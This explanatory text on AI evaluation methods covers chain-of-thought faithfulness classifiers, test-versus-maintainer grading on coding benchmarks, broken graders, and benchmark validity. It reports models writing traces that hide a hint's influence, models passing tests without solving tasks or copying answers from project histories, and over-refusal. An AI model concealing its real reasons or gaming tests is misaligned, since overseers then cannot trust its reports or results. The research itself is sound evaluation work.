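The analysis covers the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer after seeing the hint. A case counts as faithful if the chain of thought acknowledges the hint as a factor. Young applied that criterion with three automatic classifiers. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, uses the same patterns and then has a panel of three language models vote on the cases that the patterns missed. The third is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the hint was a reason for the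 answer.

The pattern search gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The 74.4% is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent with the breakdown, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

Young traces most of the disagreement to cases like one in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that its analysis also leads to B. The pattern search finds the mention of the professor and labels the trace faithful. Sonnet labels it unfaithful because the trace presents the hint as incidental and the chemistry as the reason. Young calls these criteria "mention" and "dependence" and considers both defensible.

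Which definition is better depends on the purpose. In every sampled case, the model switched to the hinted answer, so a trace that claims an independent derivation is probably misleading. The dependence definition is therefore better for readers who want an accurate account of the model's reasons. For readers who use traces to catch outside influences, a mention may be enough, since they then know the hint was there and can investigate.

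The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). Each of these two models has about 1,000 or more cases, so their reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, however, is in the top two under both classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

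### Measuring the disagreement

Two overall rates cannot show how often the classifiers disagree about individual cases. For that, the evaluator counts how many cases both classifiers label faithful, how many only one does, and how many neither does. Young reports these counts for each type of hint:

| Hint | Both faithful | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Neither | Cohen's κ | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
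| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 | 877.0 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 | 144.9 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 | 47.6 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 | 12.7 |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 | 147.8 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

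Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each classifier kept its overall rate but assigned its labels independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

For sycophancy hints, the classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.565. The pipeline labels 1,978 cases faithful (97.2%) and Sonnet 1,097 (53.9%). By chance, both would label 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of cases faithful and 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3% unfaithful, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.537. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

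McNemar's test asks whether the two classifiers have different overall rates. It uses only the cases on which they disagree. If *b* is the number that only the first labels faithful and *c* the number that only the second does, then

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the classifiers had the same underlying rate, their disagreements would split about evenly, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. For sycophancy hints, the disagreements split 883 to 2, rather than about 442 on each side, so χ² is (883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) = 877.

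Such a lopsided table suggests that one definition is a stricter version of the other. The pipeline accepts almost everything that Sonnet accepts, plus 883 further cases. The two classifiers agree about as much as their acceptance rates allow. When one accepts 97% of cases and the other 54%, kappa can't be higher than about 0.064, so a value of 0.06 doesn't mean that the classifiers are unrelated.

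The disagreements in the table for grader hints are more balanced. The overall rates are close (80.6% and 77.7%), but the classifiers disagree on 543 cases, 19% of the total, with 313 going one way and 230 the other, so neither definition can be just a stricter version of the other. Either the classifiers make errors in both directions, or they respond to somewhat different things. The evaluator can check by having each classifier score the same outputs again. If a classifier's labels change between runs about as often as they differ from the other classifier's, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If its labels are stable, the evaluator can read the disputed cases and look for a pattern.

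Young found one such pattern for metadata hints, where Sonnet is the more lenient classifier. In one example, a model writes that D fits "the expected format". The trace contains none of the listed keywords, but Sonnet counts the phrase as an implicit reference to the hint.

In a large sample, McNemar's test detects even small differences. The 2.9-point gap for grader hints, for example, is highly significant but would rarely matter in practice. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, but Young's 10,276 cases come from only 498 questions, each of which can appear many times with different models and hints. This repetition probably makes the results look more certain than they are, though hardly enough to explain a split of 883 to 2.

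### Separating a definition from its scorer

Scoring the same outputs under each definition rules out the model as the source of a difference, but it doesn't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the scorer. In Young's study, both changed at once. The pipeline used text patterns and three smaller judges, which received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, while Sonnet was the only judge under a stricter criterion. Some of the gap could reflect the quality or tendencies of the judges, and Young had no human labels to check them against.

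An evaluator can separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the judge by having each judge apply each definition. For instance, Sonnet and a second judge could each score every trace once for mention and once for dependence. A difference between Sonnet's two sets of labels would come from the definitions, and a difference between the judges under the same definition would come from the judges. Young's Sonnet run cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases, so this design would be cheap.

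These classifiers also read only the text of the chain of thought, so they can determine whether the model wrote that it used the hint, but not whether its internal computation used it. The same problem arises with definitions of reasoning that depend on a model's process as well as its answers.

### Which outputs to include

A definition also has to specify which outputs count. Young included only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which makes sense because a model doesn't need to acknowledge a hint that didn't change its answer. But each model's rate then covers a different set of questions and possibly a different mix of hints. Since the two classifiers disagree far more about sycophancy hints than about grader hints, a model that often switches to an answer suggested by a professor could fall in the ranking for that reason alone.

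Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied another common restriction, which is to measure faithfulness only where the model's answer was correct. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model's new answer changed as it should. This gives two yes-or-no results for each problem: whether the original answer was correct (*C*) and whether the model responded properly to the change (*A*). The rate of proper responses among correctly answered problems exceeds the rate among all problems by

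Δ = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two successes tend to occur together. The restriction therefore makes no difference if *A* and *C* are uncorrelated.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 problems correctly, responded properly to the change on 507, and did both on 299. Its faithfulness rate is 50.7% on all problems but 299 / 515 = 58.1% on those it answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. Problems with fewer steps were easier on both counts, which seems to explain part of the gap. The number of steps accounts for 43% of it, and Pan and Pan could not attribute the rest. Three other models also had positive gaps, from 1.6 to 6.0 points, but two of these could be due to chance.

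In theory, counting only correct answers can reverse a ranking. In one simulation, model A relies on its written reasoning 45% of the time and nearly always has a shortcut to the answer as well. Model B relies on its reasoning 70% of the time and almost never has a shortcut. Reasoning without a shortcut almost always fails in this simulation, as it might on very hard problems, so counting only correct answers discards most of the cases in which B relied on its reasoning. B leads by 70% to 45% on all problems, but A leads by 50% to 31% on the correctly answered ones.

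Pan and Pan found no clear reversal of this kind in real models. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from first to third of the four models after the restriction, but the top three were then within a point of each other. Their detector found no use of shortcuts in the main runs. They recommend scoring all the outputs where possible and otherwise stating the restriction.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

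In software, automatic tests and human judges can evaluate the same code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and its automatic grader runs tests on the code a model writes. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program working.

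In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems.

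Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the AI acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

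The direction of this gap follows partly from the main analysis's assumption that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, which means their standard cannot be more lenient than the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes to 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for the error rate it suggested made little difference. The size of the adjustment is less certain, because it is based on 47 human changes and METR's error margins don't account for the uncertainty this adds.

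METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Horizon under automatic tests | Horizon under maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
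| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 under the tests but below both under review. This fits METR's observation that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks take similar amounts of time. The large gap between the columns is better supported than the ranking of models within the second column.

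METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

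Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which matters under their definition of good code but not under the one used in the tests. They rejected others because the code didn't solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both a difference in definition and grading errors.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR staff, who were not maintainers of the projects, then reviewed 15 of the model's changes and judged none ready to accept. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

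The two studies aren't directly comparable. The earlier one required adequate tests and documentation, and all four changes that passed the human-written tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Its tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Newer models

All the models in METR's comparisons are more than a year old, and the newer evidence uses a different design. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the grading criteria, and a change scores zero if it breaks any rule they consider essential. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

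In one of their examples, the code worked but failed the maintainer's criteria. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same either way, so an ordinary test of behaviour would pass. But a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings, which the criteria ruled out.

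Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%. Other models dropped further. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving from third to last among the six models that Cognition lists for both versions.

These figures don't establish whether a stricter definition of good code reversed the ranking, because version 2.0 also has new tasks from more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. SWE-2 may write untidy code, or it may struggle with larger tasks. Scoring the saved outputs from version 1.1 under the new standards would help separate these explanations. The newer scores show that recent models still often fall short of what maintainers want, but they don't update METR's 24-point estimate, which depended on scoring the same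 changes twice.

### When the automatic grader is wrong

OpenAI's experience suggests that automatic tests shouldn't be treated as the objective side of such a comparison. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The company later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation.

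OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent and researcher review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

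The faults bias scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular class name, and so reject correct solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%, so the audit's results also depended on who did the scoring.

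The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in an average, so a faulty grader is hard to spot from the score alone. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks, because solving every sound task would earn only 70%. Models can also pass a test without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

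A second scorer can expose both kinds of error only if it scores outputs that the first one rejected as well as those it accepted. METR's maintainers reviewed every change that passed the tests but only 31 that failed, so they were well placed to find bad code that had passed but much less likely to find good code that had failed.

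## Comparing definitions across many models

When the same outputs can't be scored under each definition, an evaluator can run a separate test for each definition on many models and check whether the tests rank the models in the same order. If two tests of sycophancy rank 50 models in nearly the same order, an evaluator who only wants to compare models can use either test. If the orders differ, either the tests are noisy or they measure different things.

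Researchers usually measure this agreement with Spearman's correlation, written ρ. (Diddee and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a related statistic, for the eight models in their BenchBrowser study.) The evaluator ranks the models on each test and finds the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four models differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

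Because ρ uses only ranks, it doesn't matter if one test is much harder than the other. But ρ also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so two models that swap places may be almost tied or far apart.

### Separating the concept from the method

Two tests of truthfulness can agree for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. If both are multiple-choice, for example, they may agree because some models are better at multiple-choice questions. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this. The evaluator measures at least two concepts with at least two methods each, then correlates every measure with every other.

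In this invented example, the concepts are reasoning and truthfulness, and the methods are multiple-choice questions and open questions marked by a judge model:

| | Reasoning, multiple-choice | Truthfulness, multiple-choice | Reasoning, open | Truthfulness, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple-choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Truthfulness, multiple-choice | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, open | 0.70 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
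| Truthfulness, open | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with a repetition of itself. The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 and the two truthfulness tests at 0.65 even though their methods differ, which shows convergence. Both correlations are higher than any between reasoning and truthfulness, which shows discrimination. There is also a small method effect, since tests of different concepts correlate at 0.35 or 0.40 if they share a format but only 0.20 or 0.25 if they don't.

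The method effect would be a serious problem if the figures were reversed, with the two multiple-choice tests correlating at 0.75 and the two reasoning tests at only 0.30. An evaluator who ran only the multiple-choice tests might then conclude that reasoning and truthfulness were the same ability, when the scores mostly reflected the test format.

A strong correlation between two tests of the same capability (convergence) is weak evidence that they measure it unless they correlate less strongly with tests of other capabilities (discrimination). Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the math benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as an example. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, they give no reason to believe in a specifically mathematical ability.

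However, some different concepts should correlate. Freiesleben expects reasoning to be related to working memory but not to social intelligence, because a leading theory of human abilities connects reasoning with the first but not the second. The evaluator therefore needs to decide in advance which correlations should be high.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. A test's reliability is the correlation it would have with an equivalent repetition of itself, such as a second set of similar questions. If *r<sub>xy</sub>* is the observed correlation and *r<sub>xx</sub>* and *r<sub>yy</sub>* are the two reliabilities, the estimated correlation without noise is

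*r<sub>xy</sub>* / √(*r<sub>xx</sub>* *r<sub>yy</sub>*)

Suppose two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. With these reliabilities, two tests of exactly the same thing would correlate at only about √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.65. Dividing 0.45 by 0.65 gives a correlation of about 0.69 after correcting for unreliability, so the tests agree more than the raw correlation suggests.

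The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. It doesn't remove method effects, because a model that does well on multiple-choice questions will do so on every repetition. It is also unstable when reliabilities are low or poorly estimated, and can produce a correlation above 1.

### A test of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, ethics, refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones).

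The researchers labelled each benchmark with a concept, based on its creators' description or on the categories in HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks. The labels are broad. "Reasoning", for instance, covers school mathematics, puzzles from a law school admission test and predicting how an everyday scene continues.

The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four of these, the best model was ahead of the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, so the ranking contained little information. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from HELM's published results, apparently because of answer formats. One benchmark's instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-word answer such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

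Desai and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels. They resampled whole model families to estimate the uncertainty, because models from the same family tend to score alike.

They also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. This used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model *m* answers question *i* correctly is

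*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>m</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>)

Here *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the model's level of some hidden trait and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the question's difficulty. A model whose level equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, first with a single *θ* per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate *θ* for each. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and then checked how well each version predicted them. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If separate traits barely raise the AUC, a single trait describes the two benchmarks about as well as two traits do.

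| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Agreement within and between concepts

Safety benchmarks that shared a label agreed with each other much less than capability benchmarks that did. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were often close to zero or negative. The item-level results fit this, since separate traits helped more for safety benchmarks.

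Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate, or the benchmarks' creators may have meant different things by it. Noise could also lower the correlations, because the researchers report them without the reliability correction.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other capabilities, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly on average as those with the same label (the difference was zero to two decimal places). For example, a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark, and a single trait predicted answers to a reasoning–knowledge pair about as well as answers to two reasoning benchmarks.

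Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest exception. With both scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42, so models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones. Treating the two as separate traits improved prediction more for this pair than for any other.

This shows that one score can't replace the other, but it doesn't prove that they measure two abilities. A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, so a single tendency to refuse could produce much of the pattern. The formula with one shared trait can't represent this, because a higher *θ* always means better scores on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing this for refusal.

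### Agreement caused by the format

Desai and colleagues looked for method effects in two ways. The cleaner comparison used bias benchmarks that give separate scores for race and gender. A benchmark's gender score agreed far better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. The opposite would be expected if the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias. On average, the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias.

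The other comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The researchers used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple-choice, exact match and marking by a judge model), the coefficient for format was 0.275 and the one for concept was 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between judge-marked benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

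This second result is weaker than it looks because format and concept overlap almost completely. According to the researchers' list of scoring methods, all the judge-marked benchmarks in this comparison are refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark isn't judge-marked. That benchmark, a multiple-choice test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests, which is informative but only a single case. A full multitrait-multimethod design would also need reasoning tests marked by a judge and more refusal tests with multiple-choice answers.

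### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The same approach can show that an individual benchmark has the wrong label. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

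Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because developers rely on BBQ accuracy, which was the only bias benchmark from the study's collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

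The researchers found something similar for a fairness test in which models predict from personal details whether someone earns over $50,000. The test penalises differences in predictions between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore score worse, which could explain why the results had a strong negative correlation with knowledge benchmarks. As a check, the researchers applied the same procedure to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which kept its original label.

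The main results don't depend on old models. When the researchers split the models by release date at October 2024, eight of nine key findings held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction but was no longer statistically clear. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21. All nine findings also held when a different judge model graded four of the benchmarks.

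Item-level results and rankings occasionally disagreed. One bias benchmark correlated at 0.57 with a reasoning benchmark, but modeling them as separate traits still improved prediction by 0.063, as much as it did for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat such conflicts as reasons to look more closely and regard neither method as decisive.

### When strong models do better at everything

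Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, the dominant factor behind stronger models' higher scores on most tests. If larger or newer models do better at history, algebra and coding, tests of all three will rank models similarly even if the tests require no specific skill in common. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same concept.

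An evaluator can estimate what two tests share beyond general ability with a partial correlation:

*r<sub>xy·g</sub>* = (*r<sub>xy</sub>* − *r<sub>xg</sub>* *r<sub>yg</sub>*) / √((1 − *r<sub>xg</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>yg</sub>*²))

Here *r<sub>xg</sub>* and *r<sub>yg</sub>* are the tests' correlations with a measure of general ability. Suppose two truthfulness tests correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.9 with general ability. Their partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21. If two other tests correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.5 with general ability, their partial correlation is 0.35 / 0.75, or 0.47. The second pair has more in common beyond general ability, even though its raw correlation is lower.

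The adjustment can also remove too much. Evaluators usually measure general ability with a collection of benchmarks. If most of those benchmarks involve reasoning, adjusting for general ability removes much of what the evaluators wanted to measure.

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar structure in the scores of 29 early language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They used factor analysis to group tasks on which the same models do well, and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models. But the reasoning group included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions,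 and BBQ, which Desai and colleagues also found to belong with reasoning tasks three years later, using other models.

A larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), which Kearns summarises, covered 591 models. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmarks into categories from a theory of human abilities, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores.

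### Safetywashing

General ability matters for safety research because a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, a practice known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far common safety benchmarks allow this. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capabilities score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher means safer.

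| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Stereotype questions whose passage contains the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Stereotype questions whose passage does not | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
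| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. So TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability almost as strongly as scores on these two sections correlate with each other. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both halves of BBQ. One half consists of disambiguated questions, which are close to ordinary reading comprehension and may account for some of the connection between BBQ and reasoning in their results.

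Ren and colleagues also found that two definitions of one safety property can differ sharply in how strongly they correlate with capability. The property was calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On a broad knowledge exam, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, but only 0.20 with root mean square calibration error.

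The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose model A always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.24. Model B always says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident by nine points, but it has a better Brier score of about 0.10. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but a comparison between models will mostly reflect their accuracy.

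Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A test with a high correlation may still measure something important that improves with capability, but a better score on it is poor evidence of progress on safety in particular.

### Separating size from capability

More recent studies still find a dominant general dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations among six major benchmarks, but the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was just 0.04. Some of these correlations were based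 on as few as five models, so the weak one may be due to chance.

Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tasks, so a method that doesn't account for size will find a hidden "ability" that closely follows it. Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. The average Spearman correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from model size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks but far from all.

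The usual factor model assumes

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* its levels of a few hidden capabilities, *L* how much each task depends on each capability, and *e* the noise specific to each task. Fitted to these data, it produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes two changes. It lets each hidden capability depend partly on the logarithm of the model's parameter count. It also replaces each score *B* on a task with guessing rate *c* by a quantity based on

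log((*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*))

This stretches the scale near the top and bottom, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as semantic intuition (such as detecting sarcasm) with some reasoning, and the smallest as keeping track of many steps.

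The results don't establish Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion produced by size. Stretching the scores without using any information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still increased with size.

Adding size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. Kearns also tested whether the new capability estimates predicted a task left out of the analysis better than an existing method did. They did so on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.64). Because all 19 tasks were multiple-choice, the study couldn't detect a method effect.

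### Adjusting for release date

Kearns's approach is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because most developers don't publish their models' sizes. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead of size. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation. Adjusting for release date reduced that share to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

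Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work or the use of software tools, measure something distinct. They didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. But when Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11, three factors explained 81% of the variation and a simple average explained 77%, a small but statistically clear difference.

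The two results are compatible because a benchmark can contain a little extra information, but not enough to form a separate factor. The extra information wasn't specifically economic, since using three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks. The improvement appeared with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

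Zhu cautions that adjusting for date removes real progress as well as any irrelevant trend, because newer models are better. For choosing between current models, Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which holds the trend fixed without statistical adjustment.

### Capabilities that every model has or lacks

All these methods depend on differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival approach to evaluation, objects that the methods can't detect a capability that nearly every tested model has, or one that nearly every model lacks. If all 50 models can tell a positive film review from a negative one, their scores barely differ, so there is almost nothing to correlate. The ability may be essential to other tasks, but factor analysis won't find it. Desai and colleagues excluded a film-review benchmark because the models' scores were too close together.

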